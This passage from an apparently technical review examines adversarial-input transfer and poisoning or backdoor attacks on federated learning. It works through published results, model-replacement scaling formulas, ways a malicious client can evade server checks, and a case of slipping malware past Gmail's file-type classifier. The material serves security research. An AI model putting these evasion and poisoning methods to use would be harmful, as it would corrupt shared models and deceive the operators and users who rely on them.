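The limit is small if the clients have similar class mixes and train for only a few steps, but it can grow quickly with longer training. If b is 1.01 and the largest gradient stays at G, the sum in brackets is about 10 G after 10 steps and 170 G after 100.

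The formula that Xiong and colleagues print differs from this in two ways. First, they add up the differences between class shares before taking the absolute value. In the car-and-truck example, that gives 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and it gives zero for any two clients because each client's shares add up to one. They clearly intend the sum of absolute differences, which they use in their experiments. Second, their theorem adds the class-share term to the gradient term, but only the product of the two follows from their derivation.

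Even the corrected formula leaves out an important source of difference, because it assumes that each class looks the same to every client. For two hospitals with equal shares of tumours, it gives P = 0 and predicts identical models, even if the hospitals use different scanners. In practice, their models would diverge.

The theorem also doesn't prove that an attack fails when the class mixes differ. It sets an upper limit on the difference in loss, so a high limit allows a large difference but doesn't guarantee one. Even with a large difference, the attack can succeed on both models. Suppose the loss on an adversarial picture is 10 on the attacker's model and 4 on the victim's. With the usual loss for classifiers, a loss of 4 means that the victim's model gives the correct label a probability of about 2%, so both models are almost certainly wrong.

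The experiments partly support the predicted trend. Xiong and colleagues found rank correlations between the difference in class mixes and the difference in loss of over 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and over 0.5 on SVHN. Attack success fell steeply as the distance between the two models' weights grew. They also write that the attacks were slightly less effective on non-IID data, but they give the accuracy of every undefended model only as "below 1%", which is too coarse to show a difference. Skew may have widened the gap in loss without noticeably raising the victims' accuracy.

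### Shared starts and separate training

How long the models train apart helps reconcile the findings. Xiong and colleagues' local models have little time to diverge within a round, even when the data are skewed. Kim and colleagues' clients train separately and never average their models, so the differences build up throughout training.

Kim and colleagues ran plain federated averaging to completion, then let the clients continue training on their own data. As the clients trained longer, their models diverged further, and adversarial inputs made on one client's model fooled the others less often. Accuracy on unaltered inputs eventually fell too, because the models began to overfit their clients' data.

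Work outside federated learning suggests that a shared starting model matters less once later training has changed all the weights. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public pretrained models. When training changed only the last layers, attacks found on another classifier built from the same pretrained model were nearly as strong as white-box attacks. When training changed all the weights, those attacks worked much less well. Attacks found directly on the pretrained model remained effective in both cases, much as attacks found on old copies of the global model succeeded in Li and colleagues' experiments. An attacker may do better using the victim's starting model than using another model trained from it.

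Models can also be similar without sharing starting weights. In Kim and colleagues' study, the strong outsider succeeded on CIFAR-10 despite using a different random seed. Its model and the victim's had both learned the task well from a whole federation's data, which seems to have been enough to make them similar. A client that trains alone on a skewed share of the data has neither the victim's starting weights nor its breadth of data.

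Mamede and colleagues tried to separate these influences by comparing pairs of deepfake detectors that were alike in other respects. With AutoAttack, sharing a network design raised the success rate by 22 percentage points on average. With the other attack, sharing the same kind of pretraining added 21 points, and sharing training data added 19. Clients in a plain federation share a network design and a starting point, and they also learn indirectly from one another's data through the averaged weights. This suggests that attacks should transfer well between them, though deepfake detectors are a special case and the effects may differ in size for other models.

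The way clients train can also make their models similar. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an input different classifiers are most sensitive to. Ordinary classifiers had almost no overlap, but classifiers trained on adversarial inputs resembled one another even when their network designs differed, and adversarial inputs made with plain PGD transferred better among them. A federation whose clients all train this way could therefore have models that are individually harder to fool but more likely to be fooled by the same inputs.

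## What the search costs and how long its results stay valid

An attacker who has the victim's weights needs very little computing power to find an adversarial input. We can measure the computation in passes, where one pass runs the network on an input to get the loss and then uses backpropagation to get the gradient. PGD takes one pass per step, so a ten-step search on one photograph takes ten passes. Training takes one pass per example, so a client that has trained once on each of its 500 photographs has already done as much computing as fifty such searches.

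### Counting the passes

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one epoch, in which training uses each image once, takes 50,000 passes.

| Task | Passes | Same work in CIFAR-10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 inputs, 10 steps each | 100,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 inputs, 100 steps each | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Universal perturbation, 500 images used 100 times | 50,000 | 1 |
| Surrogate, 500 images used 200 times | 100,000 | 2 |
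| Surrogate, 50,000 images used 200 times | 10,000,000 | 200 |

The searches take a little less computation than the table suggests, because they can skip the gradients for the weights and stop once the model's output is wrong. Kim and colleagues ran all their experiments, including the training, on a type of cloud machine anyone can rent from Amazon.

Once an attacker has found a universal perturbation, they can apply it to any number of pictures without searching again, but this saves computation only if they have many pictures to alter. With the 50,000 passes in the table, the attacker could instead run a separate ten-step search on each of 5,000 pictures.

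Five hundred images may be too few to find a good universal perturbation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea and tested it on ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. A perturbation computed from 500 images changed GoogLeNet's label for just over 30% of unseen images. With 10,000 images, the figure was 79%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the smaller set had fewer than one image per class on average. A client with 500 CIFAR-10 images might do better, but none of the federated experiments described so far tested this.

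Training a surrogate can take far more work than the search itself. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika, a classifier that Gmail used to identify attachments' file types. They collected 20 million files to train surrogates for it. One epoch on that many files processes as many examples as 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, although the computation per example depends on the network.

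### What extra steps achieve

Kim and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, more PGD steps lowered the victims' accuracy under both plain federated averaging and personalised training, but made little difference to clients that had trained alone. They argue that those clients' models were less affected because they differed more from one another and were less accurate to begin with. Models that had also trained on adversarial inputs lost less accuracy as the number of steps grew.

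Extra steps may have helped partly by allowing larger changes to the image. If the team kept its usual step size, five steps could move a CIFAR-10 image an L2 distance of at most 2.8, short of the budget of 4.5. Xiong and colleagues used 100 steps in their attacks but did not report whether ten would have worked as well.

### Getting a working input to the victim

Files and emails can't change by tiny amounts, so the attacker needs a different search. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tried many replacement values, kept the best one, and repeated the process. Each candidate value required another run of the network.

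The altered file also had to keep working, so the attack changed only bytes that the file didn't depend on, such as comments. With 13 changed bytes, the attack fooled Magika at least 90% of the time on each of seven common file formats. When the files didn't have to keep working, about five bytes were enough for 90% success on a wider range of files.

Keeping the file valid added little difficulty here because most file formats have room for data that no program uses. An advertisement has less room because people read most of it. A scan has to look plausible to a doctor, and other software may resize or compress it before it reaches the classifier.

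Fooling Magika was not enough to get malware through Gmail, which had other checks. The team also had to choose a file that common virus scanners missed. They removed its .pdf extension because Gmail seemed to send files with that extension straight to a PDF scanner. Without the extension, some recipients' computers might not open the file. Google has since changed the production model.

The researchers owned the receiving account, so they could see that their message had arrived. A mail user could run the same test by opening an account with the victim's mail provider, if it runs the same filter for everyone. A fraudster who submits an altered scan to an insurer may learn that the insurer rejected the claim but not why. No one seems to have measured how often attackers lack this kind of feedback.

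Without feedback, an attacker may have to send several versions. At a transfer rate of 36%, ten versions would give about a 99% chance of at least one success if the outcomes were independent. Versions made on the same surrogate probably often fail together, which would make the real chance lower. Each failure also gives the recipient another opportunity to notice the attack.

These practical difficulties may help explain why such attacks are rare outside research. Nasr and colleagues say there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to cause harm on a production system. The usual explanation, they write, is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want.

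### When the model changes

Another training round, fine-tuning or a replacement model changes the gradients the attacker relied on. In the linear cat-and-dog example, a change of 8/255 fooled the victim's model on a cat that scored 1.0 only if at least about 90% of the gradient signs agreed. An update that reverses more than a tenth of the signs, but leaves the unaltered picture's score at 1.0, would defeat the attack. An attacker who had stopped at 6.4/255, just past the boundary, would fail after almost any reversal. Using the whole budget can therefore help an attack survive an update, even when a smaller change already works.

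Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tuned models locally after federated averaging, since attacks transferred less well as the clients' models diverged. The tuning also gave personalised models some robustness. Global models trained on adversarial inputs eventually became about as robust as personalised models trained the same way.

In that experiment, however, both the attacker's and the victim's models kept changing. If each moves a distance r from the shared model, in directions at right angles, they end up √2 r (about 1.41 r) apart, while the old shared model is only r from the victim's. An attacker may therefore do better to search on a saved copy of the shared model than on its own tuned version.

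This fits the finding by Arakelyan and colleagues that attacks made on a public pretrained model still worked after others fine-tuned it. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) includes the same study of 352 classifiers and adds that knowing the pretrained weights was as useful to an attacker as knowing all the other details of how the victim's model was built.

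### Measurements on updated models

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 test old adversarial inputs on updated models, but none seem to concern federated learning. In *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, Kim and Lee (2025; a different team from Kim and colleagues) trained image classifiers in ten stages, adding ten CIFAR-100 classes at each. They made adversarial inputs using the model from each stage, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, then tried them on the final model. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that the final model misclassified after the change, for four methods of learning new classes without forgetting old ones.

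| Training method | Attack | Made on stage 1 | Made on stage 9 | Made on the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | PGD | 70 | 86 | 89 |
| iCaRL | AutoAttack | 65 | 66 | 93 |
| GDumb | PGD | 71 | 98 | 94 |
| GDumb | AutoAttack | 11 | 73 | 97 |
| ER-ACE | PGD | 84 | 80 | 82 |
| ER-ACE | AutoAttack | 44 | 49 | 86 |
| ER-AML | PGD | 74 | 74 | 78 |
| ER-AML | AutoAttack | 27 | 38 | 84 |

PGD inputs from the first stage still fooled the final model at least 70% of the time. AutoAttack was stronger against the model it searched on, but its success rate fell by 24 to 46 percentage points one stage later. This may be because AutoAttack returns the first input that works, which may lie just past the old model's boundary. But Li and colleagues found that AutoAttack improved transfer from their surrogates, so PGD inputs may not always last longer.

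The columns are not fully comparable because an attacker at stage 1 has images from only ten classes. The final model's confidence on the classes it learned first may also have dropped, which would make those classes easier to attack.

In a similar test on handwritten digits, inputs made on the second-to-last version worked better on the last version than inputs made on the last version worked on the second-to-last. Kim and Lee attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to small input changes as they learn more classes. A federation that keeps training on the same classes might not have this problem.

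Attacks on speech recognition models can also survive fine-tuning. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned public speech models for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then attacked them with recordings altered to fool the original public models. The average word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript) rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

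The team then tested whether more fine-tuning would help, using up to 1,000 hours of Polish speech. Increasing the amount from 30 hours to 1,000 lowered the error rate under attack by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%. But they counted any transcription error as damage, and an attack that has to produce a particular sentence might not remain as effective after fine-tuning.

Replacing the model can give more protection. When Nasr and colleagues changed ten bytes per file, their attack succeeded about 90% of the time on the model they had searched on, but only 35% of the time on one trained with a different random seed. A different network design lowered the success rate further. The attacker could recover much of the loss by training several substitute models and searching for a change that fooled all of them, though this required more training. A new seed does not always protect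 much, as Kim and colleagues showed when the outsider in their study succeeded on CIFAR-10.

For federated models, the closest evidence is still Li and colleagues' 2023 test of unfinished copies of the global model. It covers changes during one training run, so it doesn't show how long adversarial inputs would keep working on later releases.

### Searching again

An attacker who receives every new version of the model can repeat the search, which takes very little computation compared with the training. The attacker could also start from the old adversarial input, which may need only a small correction.

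An update can even make some inputs easier to attack, so an attacker whose search fails today may succeed after the next release. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) ran a new 50-step search against each of seven CIFAR-10 classifiers designed to resist adversarial inputs. Even when the replacement model was more robust overall, the search succeeded on some images for which it had failed against the old model.

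The attacker can recompute a universal perturbation too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a network for five epochs on a mix of ordinary images and images with universal perturbations. A newly computed perturbation still changed the network's labels for 76.2% of unseen images, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning.

An old universal perturbation may also keep some of its effect if the operator switches to another network. In the same study, a perturbation made on VGG-19 changed the labels of more than half the pictures on each of five other networks. One made on GoogLeNet changed between 39% and 46% of the labels.

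To repeat the search, the attacker needs the new weights. If the operator stops releasing them, or the attacker leaves the federation and can't get them elsewhere, the attacker has to rely on an old copy or a surrogate. More computation can improve the surrogate, but it can't reveal how the hidden model has changed. Even with a universal perturbation or a repeated search, the attacker still has to deliver every altered input and keep it usable.

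## How the attack differs from poisoning the training

Unlike poisoning, a search for adversarial inputs does not change the model's weights. A client can poison the model only by sending an update to the server, which averages it with other clients' updates.

### Two optimisation problems

An attacker who searches for an adversarial input holds the weights w fixed and varies the change d:

maximise L(w, x + d, y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

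A poisoner holds the inputs fixed and varies its own update. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, study an attacker who picks inputs x₁, …, xᵣ and a wrong label τᵢ for each. In round t, this attacker looks for an update δ that solves

minimise Σᵢ L(w(t) + αδ, xᵢ, τᵢ) over δ

where α is the attacker's share of the average. If ten clients hold equal amounts of data, α is 0.1. The formula leaves out the other clients' updates because the attacker can't see them while computing its own.

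The search limits the size of the perturbation, but the second problem, poisoning, puts no limit on the size of δ, so the poisoner's limits are practical. The operator may notice that something is wrong if the model stops working on ordinary inputs, and the server may reject an update that looks odd.

Some poisoners only want to make the model worse. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, describe them as solving

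maximise ‖a − a′‖ over the poisoned updates

where a is the average of honest updates and a′ is the result after the server includes the poisoned ones. This distance measures how far the attack moves the weights, which is only a stand-in for the number of errors it causes.

The two kinds of attack also differ in practical ways:

| | Search after training | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After getting the final model or a substitute | During the training rounds |
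| What the attacker alters | An input | The weights, through training data or updates |
| Who is affected | Anyone who receives an altered input | Everyone who uses the model, although a backdoor does nothing until a matching input arrives |
| What the server receives | Only honest updates | At least one poisoned update, which secure aggregation may hide |
| Clients needed | One with the final weights; a surrogate may need data from several | One in a small federation, probably many in a large one |
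| Choice of trigger | The attacker picks the input, but the model determines which changes work | The attacker picks a mark, a phrase or a natural feature, and rare ones work best |
| What ends the attack | A model update that the altered input doesn't survive, if the attacker can't search again | Honest training that overwrites the change, or retraining without the poisoned updates |

Poisoning allows some attacks that a search for adversarial inputs does not. An adversarial input works only if the attacker can alter what the model receives, but a poisoner who uses a natural trigger, such as a green car, can cause errors on pictures that someone else takes. If the mail user plants a backdoor by teaching the filter to accept an odd phrase, any spammer who learns the phrase can also use it.

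Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a phone or company usually runs one model while training another, so a poisoner who queries the model in use learns nothing about the one in training. This separation doesn't hinder a searcher, who targets the model in use and can work with it.

### Dividing by ten

In the linear cat-and-dog example, the classifier multiplies each brightness value by a weight, so an attacker can lower the score by changing the brightness values or the weights. Changing the picture from x to x + d changes the score by w · d, while changing the weights from w to w + Δ changes it by Δ · x.

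The searcher chose all 3,072 numbers in d and lowered the cat's score by 1.25. A poisoner can't choose Δ directly. If ten clients with equal amounts of data send updates δ₁ to δ₁₀, the server computes

Δ = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₁₀) / 10

Suppose the nine honest updates leave the cat's score at 1.0. To lower it to 0, the boundary between cat and dog, the attacker's update has to contribute δ₁ · x = −10. If the honest clients also have cat pictures, and each of their updates contributes 0.1 to this cat's score, the attacker has to contribute −10.9.

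Training on the cat with the label "dog" would normally fall well short of that. If the attacker trains until its local model gives the cat a score of −0.1, its contribution is −1.1, which lowers the global score by only 0.11, to 0.89. If the attacker repeated this every round and the honest clients never pushed the score back up, the global model would first call the cat a dog after 23 rounds.

A faster method is to multiply the update before sending it. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, give the general formula for this method, called model replacement. An attacker who wants the global model to have weights wᵢ sends

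w + (n_S / nᵢ)(wᵢ − w)

where w is the current global model, nᵢ is the number of examples the attacker holds and n_S is the total for all clients in the round. If the model has nearly converged, the others send back something close to w, and the average comes out close to wᵢ. Among the three mail users with 100, 300 and 600 messages, the first would have to multiply by 10 and the last by about 1.7. The attacker has to know or guess n_S, which the server need not reveal.

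### Why a scaled update stands out

The smallest change to the weights that lowers the cat's score by 1 has an L2 length of 1/‖x‖. If the picture's brightness values are typically around 0.5, ‖x‖ is about 28 and the change has a length of about 0.036. The attacker's update has to be ten times as long, about 0.36, which is half the length of the classifier's full weight vector. Honest updates usually shrink as the model converges, so model replacement works best when a large update is easiest to notice.

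Lowering the weights on the cat's bright areas also lowers the score of any other picture that is bright in the same places, because brightness is never negative. An attacker who wants to avoid affecting those pictures has to change the weights in a different direction, which takes an even longer update.

A server that sees individual updates can compare their lengths, or add each update to the current model and test the result. With secure aggregation, it sees only the total. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, note that some attack studies rely on secure aggregation to hide scaled updates, but that five of the nine industry platforms they list don't offer it. They also found that scaling can noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and conclude that an attacker who wants to stay hidden should never scale updates.

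### A single attacker

Bhagoji and colleagues tested whether one malicious client could still succeed. They mainly used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small grey training images of clothing and shoes in ten classes. They split the data at random among either ten clients, all of which took part in every round, or 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. They also tested the attack on a model that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

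In the main test, the attacker wanted the model to label one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The attacker trained briefly on that picture with the wrong label, multiplied the resulting update by ten and sent it. With ten clients, the global model gave the wrong label with 63% confidence at the second step and 99% at the fourth. It still became accurate on other images.

The attacker did better when it estimated what the other clients would send. It subtracted its own contribution from the last change in the global weights and assumed the other clients would send much the same updates again. Using this estimate raised the confidence at the second step from 63% to 82%.

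The team then considered two checks that a server could add to ordinary federated averaging. In one, the server adds an update to the current model and compares the resulting model's accuracy with that of a model built from everyone else's updates. In the other, it measures whether an update lies unusually far from the rest, or unusually close to them. The simple attack failed both checks, and the accuracy of the model it produced was always more than ten percentage points below the global model's.

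Surprisingly, the scaled update changed fewer weights than an honest update and its values covered a narrower range, perhaps because a few training steps on one picture produce only small changes, even when multiplied by ten. A server that looked only for oversized updates might therefore have missed it.

To pass the checks, the attacker added two terms to its objective:

λ Σᵢ L(w(t) + δ, xᵢ, τᵢ) + L(own clean data) + ρ‖δ − δ̄‖

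where δ̄ is the other clients' average update from the round before. The first term teaches the wrong label, the second keeps the model accurate and the third keeps the update close to honest ones. The numbers λ and ρ set the balance. This version passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. When the attacker alternated between the wrong label and the other two goals, it avoided detection in almost all rounds, though it took longer to succeed. Confidence in the wrong label was 17% at the second step and 88% at the fourth.

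Corrupting the data without scaling the update failed completely. The team added 1,000 copies of the sandal, labelled as a sneaker, to the attacker's share of about 6,000 images, and the global model still didn't learn the wrong label. This agrees with the linear example, where averaging cancelled most of what the attacker's local model had learned.

These results show that one client can plant an error in a small federation, even when the server makes some checks. But that client was one of only ten, and the main test targeted a single picture. The attacker did not have to alter that picture, which is how Bhagoji and colleagues distinguish their attack from adversarial examples.

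### From adversarial inputs to backdoors

Wang and colleagues proved a theorem connecting the two attacks. Under certain conditions, if small changes to some inputs can make a model give the labels an attacker wants, a small change to the weights can make it give those labels to the unaltered inputs. The theorem covers fully connected networks in which each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and replaces negative results with zero.

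The proof changes the weights of one layer. Write a(x) for the numbers that reach this layer when the network's input is x. The construction goes as follows:

1. For each input x that the backdoor should affect, take an adversarial version x + e that the original network already gives the wanted label.
2. Look for new weights W′ such that W′a(x) = W a(x + e). The layer then responds to the unaltered input as it used to respond to the adversarial one.
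3. Also require W′a(z) = W a(z) for every clean example z, so that the layer's response to these examples stays the same.
4. Leave all other layers alone. They now receive the same numbers for x as they used to receive for x + e, so the network gives x the wanted label.

Steps 2 and 3 are a set of linear equations. They have a solution if no example's numbers at this layer are a weighted sum of the other examples' numbers. The theorem also limits the size of the change:

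‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε √n / ρ

Here n is the number of inputs that the backdoor affects, and ε is the largest change that the adversarial versions need. The number ρ, the smallest singular value of the table of all examples' numbers, is close to zero if one example is nearly a weighted sum of the others. (The formula assumes that each layer's weights have a norm of at most 1.)

In the cat-and-dog example, the adversarial picture scored −0.25. To give the unaltered cat x the same score, the poisoner needs a Δ that lowers the cat's score by 1.25, so Δ · x = −1.25, and leaves the score of every other picture z unchanged, so Δ · z = 0. The more the cat resembles a mixture of the other pictures, the larger Δ has to be. This is why Wang and colleagues aim their backdoors at unusual inputs, which they call edge cases.

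Wang and colleagues describe the conditions as mild, but the requirement on the examples is strict. At a layer that receives 512 numbers, at most 512 examples can meet it, because any further example must be a weighted sum of those. The last layer of their CIFAR-10 network receives 512 numbers, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem therefore can't guarantee unchanged outputs on a whole training set unless the layer is extremely wide. A backdoor may still exist when the requirement isn't met, since the predicted labels can stay the same even if the scores shift a little, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

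Adversarial inputs also matter less to the proof than the result suggests. If the equations have a solution, the attacker could replace x + e with any input that already has the wanted label. To make the network classify an aeroplane as a truck, the attacker could copy the layer's response to an ordinary photograph of a truck. The backdoor therefore exists with or without an adversarial input, but a nearby one guarantees that a small change to the weights is enough.

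If the theorem's conditions hold and no small change to a model's weights would give it a backdoor, the model would also have no nearby adversarial inputs. The converse does not follow, so removing a model's adversarial inputs would not prove that nobody can backdoor it.

### Why a client may not reach those weights

The theorem shows that bad weights exist close to the good ones, but not that a client can get the server to adopt them.

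To solve the equations, an attacker would need the clean examples whose outputs it wants to preserve, but a client sees only its own share. Weights that preserve the outputs on the attacker's own pictures may change the outputs on everyone else's. The server also averages the client's update with others, so the client may have to scale up its update. Even if the server accepts the update, honest clients continue training in the next round and may undo the change.

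The experiments in the same study are better evidence of what clients can achieve. For the CIFAR-10 test, Wang and colleagues collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which don't appear in the dataset, and rotated them to make 784 training pictures. The attacker labelled them all as trucks and mixed them with ordinary pictures. The federation had 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Training started from a model that was 77.68% accurate.

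The team reports that such backdoors work across five image and text tasks if 0.5% to 1% of the clients are malicious. On CIFAR-10, 0.5% is a single client. When attackers took part less often, the model learned the backdoor more slowly, but still learned it if training went on long enough. Data poisoning alone could succeed, unlike in Bhagoji and colleagues' test, probably because no honest client had images of Southwest planes, so nothing in the honest training corrected the wrong label.

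The attack became weaker when the team gave some of the planes to honest clients with the correct label, though it remained fairly strong when those clients held half of them. So a poisoner can choose the trigger, but a common one may not last. A mail user who wants the filter to accept every message containing "invoice" would be working against all the users who label such messages correctly, so a phrase that nobody else uses would be much easier to plant.

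An attacker with the final weights doesn't have to compete with other clients' updates, because no one else changes the input after the attacker has altered it. If the attacker already has an altered input that works and can deliver it, planting a backdoor would add risk for little gain. Some attackers may still do both, poisoning the model and then optimising inputs to exploit the weakness.

### How many clients could an attacker control?

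Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that it is unrealistic to assume, as poisoning studies usually do, that 10% to 25% of the clients in a large federation are malicious. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be 250 million phones. They consider up to 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for update poisoning, which requires breaking into each device.

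Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations is 100,000 phones. The team estimates that a cheap phone costs about $25, so buying 100,000 would cost $2.5 million, and buying 250 million would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would then have to keep its code compatible with an app that changes often and avoid detection by security software. Anyone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly, for instance by stealing bank logins.

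The team simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. They used existing attacks and stronger ones of their own, all meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent under plain averaging. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Update poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
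|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Data poisoning did little damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust to both data and update poisoning, but that seems too strong for update poisoning, which lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on FEMNIST and nine on Purchase. Elsewhere they argue that even a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a company, since a competitor could benefit. Their case for robustness is stronger for servers that use simple defences, where attacks by 1% of the clients usually lowered accuracy by less than one point.

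These figures don't measure backdoors, which can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. They also don't contradict the results of Wang and colleagues, whose attackers made up a larger share of the clients. In a federation as large as Gboard's, 0.5% of clients would be five million phones, five times the number that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning.

For federations of up to 100 organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective. They also think update poisoning is unlikely there, because hospitals and banks have contracts with one another and maintain their software professionally. That argument is reasonable for outsiders who break in, but less convincing for a dishonest member, who would be one client in ten or twenty and could try the attack Bhagoji and colleagues used.

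Xiong and colleagues cite the weak results of poisoning at scale as a reason to study adversarial inputs instead. One client can be enough for an attack that uses adversarial inputs.

### Attackers who don't coordinate

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) don't accept that large-scale poisoning is impractical, though they agree that a large group of infected phones would be hard to coordinate. They write that previous attacks typically needed about 20% of the clients, or 200,000 devices in a federation of a million, and that the devices had to exchange information to send consistent updates.

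One proposed attack uses malware that works alone on each phone. The malware computes an honest update, then adds a change in a direction fixed in advance. It sets the size of the change using only the global models the phone has received so far. In the researchers' tests, this attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks, and they conclude that federated learning is much less secure than people had believed.

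With this method, the attacker doesn't have to coordinate the infected phones but still has to infect them. Mouri and colleagues tested attacks with 1% to 30% of phones infected. Even the lowest share is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for update poisoning. Mouri and colleagues point to real malware that spread widely and acted without supervision. Such malware might reach 1% of a federation's phones, but their experiments can't show how likely that is.

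### Backdoors under less ideal conditions

Chen and colleagues also criticise the common assumption that the attacker can take part whenever it likes. They calculate that if a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random in each round, the attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of at least four malicious clients in a round. (If the server never picks the same client twice in one round, 69 are enough.) One client has only a 0.001% chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row.

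The second calculation applies to one client acting alone, and random selection is a much less serious obstacle for a group of poisoners. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the server picks at least one of them in about 67% of rounds, and the chance that it does so five rounds in a row is about 13%.

Chen and colleagues then tested six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data under both ideal and more practical conditions. In the more practical tests, the clients' data were less alike, some devices trained less than others and some updates never arrived. The server used plain averaging with no defence against poisoning, as did most of the platforms the team surveyed. The team averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds because a single final score can be high by chance.

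Several attacks worked almost every time on many of the datasets under ideal conditions, but results varied widely under practical ones. On a dataset of hospital records, the edge-case attack from Wang and colleagues kept working while three others mostly failed. On shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate when malicious clients made up one particular share of the total, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs also collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still did well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets.

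Realistic conditions make backdoors less reliable, but they don't remove the danger. The test may even have favored the attacker, because 1% to 10% of the clients were malicious. Chen and colleagues call that range practical, but its lower end is ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for data poisoning.

### Are poisoned updates the attacker's only route?

Chen and colleagues write that poisoning local updates is "the only way" for an adversary to disrupt or manipulate the learning process. This is correct for a client in plain federated averaging, because the server computes the new weights only from the old ones and the clients' updates.

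However, the attacker doesn't have to control the client that sends the update. In a federated version of the 2008 attack on spam filters, honest clients would train on mail from outsiders and upload the resulting updates without knowing anything was wrong. The poison would still reach the model through the updates, as Chen and colleagues say, but blocking malicious clients would not stop it.

Chen and colleagues study only poisoning, but a reader could easily take their phrase "the only way" to cover every attack by a client. Their statement would be false if it were about causing errors, because the participant in Kim and colleagues' experiment sent only honest updates and still made the shared model misclassify nearly every altered CIFAR-10 image. Chen and colleagues' estimates of how rarely a malicious client gets to take part also don't apply to a client that behaves honestly in every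 round and attacks after the last one.

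## How much poisoning adds to an optimised input

An attacker who plans to alter inputs can also poison the training so that the alterations work better. In several attacks on federated learning, a client computes a trigger that already pushes the global model towards a chosen label, then trains its update to strengthen the trigger's effect. Studies of these attacks usually report only the combined success rate, much of which the attacker might have achieved by training honestly and searching for a trigger afterwards.

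### How the two methods combine

Each time the server picks a malicious client, the client typically does the following:

1. It takes the current global model and holds the weights fixed.
2. It searches for a change that makes this model give the wanted label to many of its own pictures. This is the search for a universal perturbation again, often confined to a small patch.
3. It adds the change to some of its pictures, labels them with the wanted class, and trains on them alongside its ordinary pictures.
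4. It uploads the update, and searches again the next time the server picks it.

The linear cat-and-dog example shows why the two methods help each other. The best change within the budget lowered one cat's score from 2.0 to 0.75. The poisoned weights then have to remove only the remaining 0.75, compared with almost 2.0 for an arbitrary pattern. If the poisoner is one of ten equal clients, averaging divides its change by ten, so the change it submits must be ten times as large, or 7.5 and almost 20 respectively.

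*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attack of this kind. The malicious clients behave honestly until the global model is close to convergence, then fit small patches to the model and start poisoning. Until they start poisoning, they are in the same position as an attacker who only searches for adversarial inputs.

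Two later attacks, A3FL and IBA, became the usual points of comparison. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, describes both. In A3FL, one malicious client optimises a patch on its own data and shares it with the others. In IBA, the attacker trains a second neural network to generate the trigger, stopping once the trigger succeeds often enough on local data.

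In *SPA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the poisoning step so that their client trains the model to represent altered pictures internally much as it represents real pictures of the target class. They call the optimised alteration a "natural backdoor" because the global model is already sensitive to it.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DOPA*, changed the search. Their client makes three copies of the global model and trains each briefly on a different part of its data with a different learning rate, to imitate the ways other clients might change the model. It then looks for one patch δ that works on all the copies:

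δ ← δ − η(1 + λC) Σₖ wₖ gₖ

Here gₖ is the gradient of the attack's loss on copy k, and wₖ is larger for copies that the patch already fools. C is the average cosine similarity between pairs of gradients, with negative values counted as zero. The patch therefore changes faster when the copies' gradients point in similar directions.

### Before and after poisoning in BackFed

For the CIFAR-10 test, Dao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network for 2,000 rounds with 100 honest clients, reaching 74% accuracy. Ten of the clients then turned malicious for 300 rounds, and the server picked ten clients at random in each of those rounds. Training continued for another 300 rounds after the attack stopped.

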